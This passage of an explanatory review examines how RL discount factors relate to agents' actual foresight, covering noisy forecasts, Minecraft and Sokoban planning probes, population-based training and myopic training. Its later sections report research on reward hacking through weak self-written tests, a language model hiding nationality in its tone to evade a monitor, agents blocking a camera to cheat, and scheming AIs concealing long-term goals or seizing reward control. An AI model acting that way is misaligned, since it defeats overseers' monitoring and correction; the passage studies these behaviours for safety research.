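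All three agents in Park and colleagues' puzzle table had the same training discount factor, but with enough data their success rates ranged from 16% to 96%. A discount horizon of 1,000 steps therefore doesn't guarantee a planning horizon anywhere near that long. However, Park and colleagues didn't compare values of γ within a task or measure any agent's time preference.

### A patient agent with noisy forecasts

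Poor foresight can produce a regular pattern of choices that looks just like discounting. Gabaix and Laibson prove this in *Myopia and Discounting* for an agent that is perfectly patient but can only estimate the value of future events. Its forecasts are right on average, and it combines each one with what it expected beforehand (its prior). The noisier the forecast, the more the agent relies on the prior.

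For a simple version, suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of v, and the forecast of a reward t steps away has noise with a variance of st. If both follow a normal distribution, the agent's best estimate is its forecast multiplied by

D(t) = v / (v + st) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = s/v.

This is the hyperbolic curve from the first section. With α = 0.1, the agent on average values a reward of 2 that is ten steps away at 1, so it is as likely as not to prefer an immediate reward of 1. Its choices between sooner and later rewards would look like hyperbolic discounting. Yet it cares about a reward in ten steps as much as one now, and it would always wait if it knew the later reward was larger.

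Comparing two rewards at the same delay helps identify such an agent, but only if we repeat the comparison. Suppose v = 1 and the rewards are 1 and 2, both 20 steps away. If its forecast errors are independent, the agent picks the larger reward only about 69% of the time, whereas an impatient agent that knew both amounts would always pick it.

We could also test the agent again after more practice. Gabaix and Laibson predict that agents discount less when they have more relevant experience or spend more time thinking about the choice. Better forecasts alone should not change a genuine time preference. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, agents also reverse their preferences as rewards come closer, but they don't want to commit themselves in advance, because the reversals come from imperfect foresight and not a lack of self-control.

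Their theory isn't about neural networks, and a trained critic needn't combine its forecasts with a prior in this way. Some training methods do have a similar effect. For instance, Amit and colleagues' penalty on large values pulls estimates towards zero, as a lower γ does. But Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which could lead an agent to give up a real reward now for a later one that never comes.

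The prior also matters. If the agent expects a typical reward to be 1 instead of 0, it will underestimate a distant reward of 2 but overestimate one of 0.5. Discounting can't cause the overestimate, since it never makes a reward look larger than it is. Offering small distant rewards as well as large ones could therefore help us tell poor forecasting from impatience.

### How far ahead an agent needs to look

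Many standard tasks don't require much foresight. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) analysed 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks, for which they could calculate exact values. They asked how many steps ahead an agent would have to search to find the best next action if it judged everything after those steps by playing at random. Their "effective horizon" is based roughly on this number. It is a property of the task, unlike the effective horizon that researchers calculate from γ.

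In many of these tasks, one step of search is enough. The agent can try each action, play randomly from there, and choose the action with the best average result. Laidlaw and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed on tasks with this property and fail on the others. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan far ahead, whatever its γ.

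A task that needs little search can still depend on patience. In the two-choice task of Naik and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of 1 immediately or 2 after a delay. One step of search is enough to find the better option, because random play after each choice quickly reveals that the later reward is larger, but an agent trained at γ = 0.8 should still take the 1. The combination lock is the reverse case. It needs a long search because random play almost never opens it, but there is no smaller reward along the way that an impatient agent would take instead.

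## Do trained agents look further ahead than their discount suggests?

Some trained agents complete tasks that last tens of thousands of steps, although their discount horizons cover only a few hundred. This is weak evidence that they plan further ahead than their discount suggests, because an agent can get through a long task by pursuing one nearby reward after another.

### Many short stages

Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps and offers a total reward of 10. In one version, the agent gets the whole reward at the end. In the other, it gets a reward of 1 after every 100 steps. In both, the agent receives a small penalty for each step forward and none for staying put.

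| | One reward of 10 at step 1,000 | Ten rewards of 1, 100 steps apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at the start, no discount | 10 | 10 |
| Value at the start, γ = 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.58 |
| Highest cost per step worth paying, no discount | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest cost per step worth paying, γ = 0.99 | 0.000004 | 0.006 |

If each step carries a penalty of 0.001, an agent that exactly follows a discount factor of 0.99 will stay put in the first version and finish the second. In the second, it only needs to consider the next reward, which has a discounted value of 0.37 at the start of each stage, while the penalties for the 100 steps towards it total only 0.06 after discounting. Someone who watched only the second version might conclude that the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead, when planning 100 steps ahead would be enough.

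To tell these apart, we need a choice that has no benefit until much later. Suppose steps carry no penalty, but the tenth reward requires a key that the agent can pick up only at the start, and fetching it takes five steps. An agent without a discount gets the key. At γ = 0.99, delaying the first nine rewards lowers their discounted value by 0.03, while the tenth reward adds only 0.00004, so the agent leaves the key behind. It then works steadily for 900 steps and collects the first nine rewards, but can't get the tenth.

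### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, dig for iron, and make better tools before searching deep underground. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trained an agent called DreamerV3 to do this without human examples. Episodes lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes at 20 steps per second.

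DreamerV3's training discount factor was 0.997, which gives a discount horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds in Minecraft. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. At this discount factor, a reward 20 minutes away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³².

The agent didn't have to rely on that reward alone, because it received a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones. These began with a log, planks, sticks and a crafting table, and ended with an iron pickaxe and the diamond. Its input also included a record of the items it had obtained so far that episode. It could therefore learn what to do at each stage without remembering or working out the whole sequence.

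DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It trains its policy and critic on imagined sequences of 16 steps, less than a second of play, and the critic estimates the reward after that. The world model can predict video 45 frames ahead, but when the agent acts, its policy network picks each action without using the model to look ahead. Rewards beyond the 16 steps can therefore affect its choices only through what the critic learned in training.

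The agent learned to do some work that brought no immediate reward. Each milestone is rewarded only once per episode, but some items need several units of a material, so the agent had to keep gathering after the reward for the first unit. This shows that its actions serve later milestones, but that may only require looking ahead to the next one.

Some stages may well take longer than 333 steps, especially the search for diamonds. A reward that far away can still guide an agent if the other rewards are small. The only other reward in this task was 0.01 for each heart of health restored and −0.01 for each heart lost. If we ignore any later reward for healing, an agent that follows γ = 0.997 should give up a heart to get a guaranteed diamond up to about 1,500 steps away. DreamerV3's success at the task doesn't show whether it would make this trade.

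In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, that the agents were still finding diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Their average score was 9.1, compared with 5.1 for PPO agents with the same discount factor γ, so γ can't explain why PPO made less progress.

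The designers also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, where a player may have to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. They calculated that an untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have about a 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ chance of holding it for 400 steps. Without this change, the agent would never have discovered the reward. The discount wasn't the obstacle, because a reward 400 steps away keeps 30% of its weight at γ = 0.997.

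A later agent, Dreamer 4, gives even weaker evidence of long plans. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how a sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks, so the agent doesn't have to work out their order. Practice inside the world model helped most with the harder milestones and made the agent reach them sooner, but these gains could come from carrying out each stage better.

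### Why low discount factors usually fail

Neural networks trained with a low γ usually do badly even in tasks where no nearer reward competes with a distant one, although an agent with a low γ can in principle pursue the distant reward. Van Seijen and colleagues looked for the reason, partly because a low γ can lead to a better undiscounted score than a high one. In one of their tasks, an agent has twelve steps to collect several objects. An agent with a high γ goes for the most valuable object first and runs out of time, while one with a lower γ starts with a less valuable object nearby and collects them all.

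One experiment used a row of 50 squares with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right. Going left is always best, whatever the discount factor. When the agent stored a separate value for every square, it learned to go left at every discount factor tested. When neighbouring squares shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, performance collapsed below a certain discount factor. That threshold was higher when more squares shared a parameter. Poor exploration couldn't explain the failure, because the algorithm updated every action in every square in turn.

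Van Seijen and colleagues found evidence against the common explanation that a low γ hurts performance by making the difference in value between the best action and the next best too small. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made every difference 100 times larger but didn't help. They also tested whether the differences were too small relative to the values themselves. Adding 100 to every value should have made that problem worse, but it had little effect.

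Their own explanation is that a low γ makes the differences in value between actions very unequal across states. Consider a corridor with a single reward of 1, where a step in the wrong direction makes the route two steps longer. At γ = 0.8, the right direction is better by 0.29 when the reward is one step away, but only by 0.000005 when it is fifty steps away. At γ = 0.99, the two differences are 0.020 and 0.012. A network trained to reduce its average error may have errors of similar size everywhere. At γ = 0.8, an error of 0.001 would be harmless near the reward, but far from it the agent couldn't tell which way to go.

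Their solution is to have the network learn the logarithm of the value. A reward n steps away has a value of γⁿ, and the logarithm of γⁿ is n times the logarithm of γ, so every extra step changes the logarithm by the same amount. At γ = 0.8, the right direction is then better by 0.45 at every distance. The full formula is

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d

where x is the ordinary value, and c and d set the scale and starting point. The small term γᵏ prevents the logarithm from going to minus infinity when x is 0. It also limits how far away a reward can be before the network loses track of it, which is roughly k steps for a reward of 1.

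Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the algorithm learns the values of rewards and penalties separately and subtracts the penalty value from the reward value when choosing an action. Averaging logarithms underestimates the average of the original numbers, so when outcomes are random, the algorithm does part of its averaging on the ordinary scale. With these changes, the agent learned to go left in the 50-square task at every discount factor tested.

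Van Seijen and colleagues then built the method into DQN, a standard version of Q-learning with a neural network, and tested it on 55 Atari games scored without a discount. They picked γ using six of the games. Ordinary DQN did best at 0.99, a discount horizon of 100 steps. The logarithmic version did best at 0.96, a horizon of 25 steps, and performed strongly there. With k set to 100, the network could still represent the value of a reward about four discount horizons away. Much lower discount factors, such as 0.1 and 0.5, brought no improvement, and they suspect DQN's other settings didn't suit such low values.

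These results concern how well an agent can foresee distant rewards. The logarithm helps the network track those rewards but doesn't make the agent value them more. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that their method converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning with the same γ when each state and action has a separate value. In the two-choice task of Naik and colleagues, a perfectly trained logarithmic agent with γ = 0.8 would still take the immediate reward of 1 over the later reward of 2.

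### Reading a plan from a network

Scores give only indirect evidence of foresight, but researchers have also found plans inside trained networks. Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled room. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network for such tasks, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and it can update this memory several times before each move. It has no built-in rules of the game or procedure for searching through possible moves, so any planning ability had to come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

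In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC that solved 97.3% of new puzzles, each with four boxes on an eight-by-eight board. To find its plans, they used linear probes, which predict something from a weighted sum of the numbers in a network. For each square, a probe read the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored there and predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it would never do so again. The researchers could check each prediction by letting the agent finish the puzzle.

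In the network's second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction, where 1 means no missed pushes and no false alarms. A probe given only the board, including the neighbouring squares, scored about 0.4. The network had therefore computed information about its future pushes that a simple formula couldn't get from the local layout.

The predictions can be drawn on the board as arrows, which usually connect into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, sometimes several at once. In one puzzle, the network's first plan was to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within the next few updates, before the agent had made the mistake, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open.

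Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC of the same design and measured how far ahead it plans. On difficult puzzles, their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They left out the first five steps of each puzzle, when the plan is still forming.

Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's move a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten. These did only slightly better than probes given only the board. The network apparently stores the routes that boxes will take, but not the timing of moves in any simple form, so we can't tell from these plans how much the network discounts each part for delay.

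### Changing the plan

A probe might find information that the network stores but doesn't use. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles in which the agent normally takes a short route instead of a long one. They altered the network's memory while it played. They added the probe's pattern of numbers for "never" on squares along the short route, and its pattern for the direction that leads along the long route at the start of that route.

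With this intervention in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts. In puzzles where a box had a short and a long route, the agent pushed it the long way in 80.6% of attempts. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 28% and 4% of attempts, respectively. The plan detected by the probes also changed to the long route, so the agent wasn't merely making a wrong turn.

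The effect was weaker when Taufeeque and colleagues edited plans in standard difficult puzzles instead of these specially designed ones. On average, 49% of their edits changed a box's direction as intended. Many of the failures involved a push that would have made the puzzle unsolvable, which the agent tended to avoid. The figure rose to 82% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's plan for its own walking worked only 7% of the time, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes. After an edit towards a worse route ended, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it.

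Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism. Certain numbers in the memory stand for directions. If the number for "right" is high at some square, the agent will push a box right when it reaches that square. The connections between these numbers encode how each push moves a box, so a planned push right from one square can lead to a planned push from the next square to the right. Negative values at walls and other obstacles stop the route from spreading there.

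It is less clear whether the network compares several complete plans and picks the best. Bush and colleagues think it evaluates its plans, because it drops routes that won't work. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds several plans at once, and their probes found no estimate of what each plan was worth, though they have little confidence in this negative result. If the network does compare plans by value, the discount could affect the comparison. If it instead uses learned rules to improve a single plan, the discount would affect its choices only through the rules that training reinforced.

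### Boxes pushed too early

The agent gets a small reward for each box it puts on a target and a much larger one for finishing the puzzle. Sometimes the agent pushes the first box onto a target so early that it can't finish. This looks like impatience, because it takes a quick reward and loses a bigger one later.

The researchers could test this by giving the network extra "thinking steps", in which it sees the same board again and updates its memory but the agent doesn't move. Bush and colleagues gave their network five such steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, and its plans became steadily more accurate. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Without those steps, the agent failed some puzzles that it solved with them, and in these it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

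Thinking steps don't change the network's parameters, so they shouldn't affect a time preference. The mistakes therefore come at least partly from a lack of foresight. Taufeeque and colleagues are moderately confident in a similar explanation, that the extra time lets the network find a complete solution before it commits itself.

Their agent also sometimes walks in a loop at the start of a puzzle before making a push it can't undo, and its plans change 60% faster during these loops than at other times. When they trained an agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it stood still more often during loops but spent the same number of steps on them. This suggests that the agent was using the loops to gain time to plan.

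Each step in this version of the game subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so an agent that loops gives up a little reward now for a better chance of more later. This is some evidence of willingness to wait, but only over short delays. It is also compatible with ordinary discounting. At γ = 0.97, for example, a six-step loop reduces the value of everything that follows by 17%, which can be worthwhile if the alternative is an unsolvable puzzle.

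### Plan length and discount horizon

Bush and colleagues trained their agent with a γ of 0.97, which gives a discount horizon of 33 steps. The 50-step predictions reach about one and a half times as far, though this comparison is rough because they come from the other group's network. At γ = 0.97, a reward 50 steps away still has 22% of its weight, so plans of this length are no reason to think that training made the agent more patient than its discount implies.

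An agent can also make most of the sacrifices that Sokoban requires without being more patient than its discount factor implies. In Bush and colleagues' version, putting a box on a target earns 1 and finishing the puzzle earns 10. With γ = 0.97, an agent should give up an immediate 1 for a certain 10 up to about 75 steps away, and each puzzle ends after at most about 120 steps.

Fifty steps may not be the network's planning horizon either, because the network could plan the last box correctly at the start without that part of the plan affecting its first move. Experimenters could test this by moving a wall beside the last target and seeing whether the agent's first moves change. The puzzles where the first push can block a later box give some evidence that they would change, at least after enough computation.

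Bush and colleagues don't compare their agent's plans with its discount horizon, and none of the five main findings that Taufeeque and colleagues list concerns the discount. A direct test would train the same network with several discount factors, such as 0.9, 0.97 and 0.995, and use probes to measure how far ahead each version plans. To separate an agent's willingness to wait for a reward from its ability to plan ahead, experimenters could also offer each version a choice between a quick reward and a larger, later one, and use the probes to check that it can plan both routes.

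## Can training on immediate reward alone produce an agent that works for later reward?

When γ = 0, a learning algorithm credits an action only with the reward that comes immediately after it. An agent trained this way should never give up immediate reward to get more later, so if it does, something other than the discount must be the cause.

A flawed update can make training at γ = 0 produce a bad policy, as it did when Nota and Thomas's agent learned the worst one. But an agent can also learn to work for later reward with correct updates, because other parts of its training may favour agents that do well in the long run.

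### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, adapted the prisoner's dilemma to test whether training on immediate reward alone can produce an agent that works for later reward. In the standard game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the adapted game, the agent plays against its own previous action, so its reward depends on both that action and its current one.

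| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating now lowers the current reward by 1/2 in either row, and having cooperated on the last step raises it by 1 in either column. The agent gives up 1/2 now to gain 1 on the next step, which is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/2. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2, but at γ = 0 the agent should still defect.

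The agent can't observe its previous action, and its policy has one parameter, which sets the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues first trained agents of this kind at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. The agents almost always learned to defect.

The next experiment added population-based training, a method for adjusting settings such as the learning rate while many agents train in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% of agents with copies of agents from the top 20%, including their parameters, and then randomly changes all the agents' settings. The reward function was unchanged and REINFORCE still used γ = 0, but the agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large and T was small.

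If an agent cooperates with probability p on every step, its average reward is p − p/2 − 1/2, or (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. REINFORCE compares the two actions an agent could take now. Cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 1/2, so REINFORCE lowers p. The copying compares whole agents, and an agent's score includes the benefit of its own earlier cooperation, so the copying favours agents with a higher p.

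The score was just the reward on the last step of each interval, and agents sometimes cooperated even when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues give an example of five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. If one of them switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 and the method replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the remaining cooperators still earn 0, so the method starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

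The same thing happened in a prediction task with no discount factor. A program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged 0, so predicting 0 for both gave the lowest expected error on the current step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other on the next step. Doing this added at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but made the next prediction easier. Programs almost never learned to do this under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training with many learners.

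### Learning from a misleading average

Krueger and colleagues thought population-based training could work both by selecting for reward over more than one step and by exploiting the correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. They tested each mechanism with an algorithm that had only that one.

For the longer span, a second REINFORCE loop replaced the copying and adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate in this version too, but only when T was greater than 1.

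The correlation experiment used Q-learning at γ = 0, with one agent and no copying. The agent estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards it has received for that action. If each action followed cooperation half the time and defection half the time, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But the agent usually repeats the action with the higher estimate, and it acts at random only 10% of the time. Most of its cooperation therefore follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −1/2. As a result, the estimate for cooperating can be higher, even though defecting would earn 1/2 more on any particular step.

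While such an agent is cooperating, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise its estimate of the value of defecting. When that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, until the estimate for defecting falls and it goes back to cooperating. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time, and its two estimates stayed close together.

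The result is fragile, though. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, only ten agents mostly cooperated. Each run also started with cooperation as the previous action and an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection. Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect. With it, some agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that cooperation is possible with γ = 0, but not that it is common.

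None of these agents predicts the reward its cooperation will bring on the next step. They resemble the bus manager who replaces worn engines because of a rule.

### Moving the agents around

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call context swapping. Each agent plays in its own copy of the environment, but the agents move to different copies after every step. If an agent cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever agent plays in that copy next, so cooperating no longer improves its own score relative to the others.

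Swapping the agents around reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain REINFORCE, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten agents and copying after every step. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time once the agents were swapped.

The remedy failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to come back. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict the next click, so its updates never credited it for changing its readers. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and copying every ten steps, made predictions more accurate but also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster.

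More accurate recommenders might change readers more for other reasons, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with population-based training had changed their readers more than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Swapping had no clear effect on these changes, probably because the copies of the news service become different over time, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

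### Choosing the best of several agents

Designers do something similar whenever they train several agents and keep the one with the highest total reward. Suppose they train ten agents at γ = 0.8 in the two-choice task of Naik and colleagues, and one never discovers the immediate reward on the left. It goes right and earns twice as much as each of the other nine, which go left. The designers keep this agent, which looks patient because it failed to learn the policy that is optimal at that discount factor.

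*Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 essay on how an AI might come to care about what happens after its training episode, describes tuning training settings as a weak form of this selection. It leaves open whether tuning is strong enough to matter. By a rough calculation, choosing the best of 2,000 runs supplies at most 11 bits of information, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. That is enough to find a trait that one agent in 2,000 already has, but not to build a complicated strategy that none has. Population-based training is more powerful because it selects repeatedly and the selected agents keep learning.

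### When the reward contains a forecast

Training at γ = 0 can also produce far-sighted behaviour if the immediate reward is based on a forecast of later outcomes. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, an AI adds a feature to a program in each episode, and a programmer scores the feature by guessing how many new users it will bring. The AI may learn to score well by predicting the number of new users itself. Its work then helps the company grow over months, although its training ignores everything after the score. The essay credits the general point to Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training as a safety measure.

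The bus manager with γ = 0 whose immediate rewards equalled another manager's long-run values was a case of this. We can also convert the rewards back. Let M(s, a) be the score for taking action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. An agent with a discount factor of γ will assign exactly these long-run values to its actions if its immediate reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

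where the maximum is over the next actions a′. For replacing a worn engine at γ = 0.9, this gives 4.31 − 0.9 × 5.34, or −0.5, which is the original cost of the replacement. Perfect training on M at γ = 0 and perfect training on R at γ = 0.9 therefore produce the same behaviour. To know how far ahead an agent's training reaches, we need to know what the rewards measure as well as the discount factor.

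Designers training a patient agent can wait for the results and let the algorithm work out which actions led to them. If they score each action immediately instead, a judge has to predict the results, and the agent may learn to influence the judge. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, adapts an example from Ngo in which an AI plans a novel containing propaganda for AI. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve the plan, but one who doesn't is less able to predict the novel's effects.

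Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes a way to get long-term predictions from a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. For an event ten years away, the model could predict each year what it will predict the following year. Each prediction is scored against the next one, and only the final prediction is scored against the event. This is a form of bootstrapping, with the model's answers in place of a critic's estimates. Errors could therefore build up along the chain, as they did for the agents that Park and colleagues trained on long combination locks.

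### Does myopic training produce myopic reasoning?

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only short-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the agent considers only the short term. Myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic cognition, which, according to the essay, nobody has defined precisely.

Its main example is a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode's reward should press the button, but one that counts the next episode's reward at more than a tenth of its full value should not.

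But an agent of the second kind might reason that the agent in the previous episode was almost identical to itself and so made the same choice. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably did too, which would make its own reward for this episode 1 − 10, or −9. If it doesn't, its reward is probably 0. It might therefore leave the button alone to protect its current reward, and someone who watched only the button would think that it cared about the next episode. The Q-learning agents cooperated because of the same correlation, though they learned it from their average rewards rather than by reasoning.

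Training should discourage this line of reasoning. By the time an agent decides, its predecessor has already chosen, so pressing the button always earns 1 more than not pressing. An algorithm that compares actions will reinforce pressing, just as plain REINFORCE reinforced defection. *Non-myopia stories* accepts this argument but gives two exceptions. Training can't correct an agent after training has ended, and it won't discourage a sacrifice that also brings more reward in the current episode.

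Training also does nothing to discourage a long-term goal that requires no sacrifice of immediate reward. In the essay's example, an AI earns a reward each day for the stamps it collects that day. It might learn the goal of collecting as many stamps as possible, with no time limit, because that goal is simpler than one with a midnight deadline. If nothing it does today affects tomorrow's stamps, the two goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward. If it could collect more tomorrow by collecting fewer today, pursuing the goal without a deadline would reduce today's reward, and training would discourage it. So the outcome depends on whether training includes such choices, which we would also need to test the agent's patience.

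*Non-myopia stories* gives another argument, taken from Evan Hubinger, that a long-term goal can help an agent earn more immediate reward. Suppose the stamp collector is rewarded for stamps of every colour but wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up the other colours and earns less. If it wants blue stamps for ever, it has a reason to collect every colour during training, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can pursue blue stamps later. Training could then favour the agent with the long-term goal because it earns more immediate reward. This requires an agent that knows it is in training and understands how training would change it, which is far beyond any agent in the experiments above.

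Few demonstrations supported these arguments when the essay appeared. In the discussion below it, its author wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown an agent becoming far-sighted in this way without an outer loop such as population-based training. A reader pointed to the Q-learning agents of Krueger and colleagues, but those needed a special starting point.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

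Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers an AI that wants as much reward as possible within its current episode. If seizing control of the process that assigns rewards would take at least six months, and the AI's episodes are shorter than that, it has no reason to start. It might even report other AIs that were trying, if that earned it reward. It is also easier to test than an AI with longer-term goals. If we put it in an episode where bad behaviour earns more reward, it should reveal that it is willing to behave badly, whereas an AI with longer-term goals may prefer to keep hiding them.

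This reassurance depends on where the episode ends. In *Two concepts of an episode*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith counts a goal as reaching beyond the episode if it extends past the period whose events can directly affect the training updates. That period may be longer than the task. For instance, if designers sometimes go back and edit the rewards for old episodes, the AI could learn to care about whether anyone will ever change its reward in the database. It would then have a reason to seek lasting control over the database, even if each task took only a few minutes.

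An AI could also acquire a long-term goal from short episodes if designers reward actions that they expect to raise a company's long-term profit. If the designers judge well enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that really pursues long-term profit, though the AI might instead care only about their approval. The updates push towards the profit goal even though none of them depends on the actual profit. Carlsmith thinks that training AIs to pursue long-term goals makes goals beyond the episode more likely, whether the episodes are long or short.

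*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) adds two arguments about language models. First, before reinforcement learning, these models learn from text that often refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. A model might therefore start reinforcement learning with an interest in reward for its other copies, and keep that interest if training rarely penalises it. Second, a model might protect its long-term goals by behaving well in training, and developers who keep revising their methods until the results look good would tend to select such a model. The essay describes this second possibility as moderately likely. It would be another case of selection that the discount factor doesn't control.

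### Using a short horizon to restrain an agent

Far-sighted behaviour could arise despite short-sighted training, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that a short training horizon can also prevent it. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to stop agents from getting high rewards through undesirable plans with several steps, where each step is useless without the others. An overseer scores how useful each action seems for the future, without seeing what happens next. The agent optimises only this approval plus the immediate reward, as if γ were 0.

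They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. The only difference was whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for code that passed and for correct tests, even if the tests didn't cover the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write very simple tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less training reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. Designers who picked the method with the higher training reward would therefore choose ordinary training and get worse code.

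In the second, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. This change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

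The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning it before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent's reward is 1 for each box and −0.01 for each step, so a far-sighted agent can do better by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first. Agents that optimised over longer horizons were more likely to do this. Agents that optimised one step at a time, with accurate approval, pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to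 complete the task, but they still performed well over a range of horizons without blocking the camera.

These horizons are limits on how many steps ahead the agent looks, as in bounded planning, not discounts. If the limit is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still indirectly influence the agent's choice, because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do next, and it will choose that next action by looking one step past the current limit.

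In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) partially replicated the published results for agents trained with PPO, confirming the numbers from the released data without fully retraining the agents. The ordinary agents cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agents cheated 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The published settings include γ = 1, and the code creates the short horizon by splitting each episode into smaller ones. An agent can therefore be trained with a discount factor of 1 and still learn nothing from rewards beyond the current step.

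The restraint disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by giving it to a separate, frozen model and checking whether that model made the correct decision. The agent still optimised a single step, but the score for that step now depended on the result of the second, and the agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone.

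Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it may have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. They point out that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it won't occur. Language models that learn to predict one word at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, and a model whose developers have given it a particular character might pursue plans that its reinforcement learning never rewarded.

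Outside simple grids, the overseer's approval will have to come from people or other models, both of which make mistakes. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with simple learned predictors of good and bad behaviour. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.

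## Does an agent's horizon carry over to longer tasks and changed conditions?

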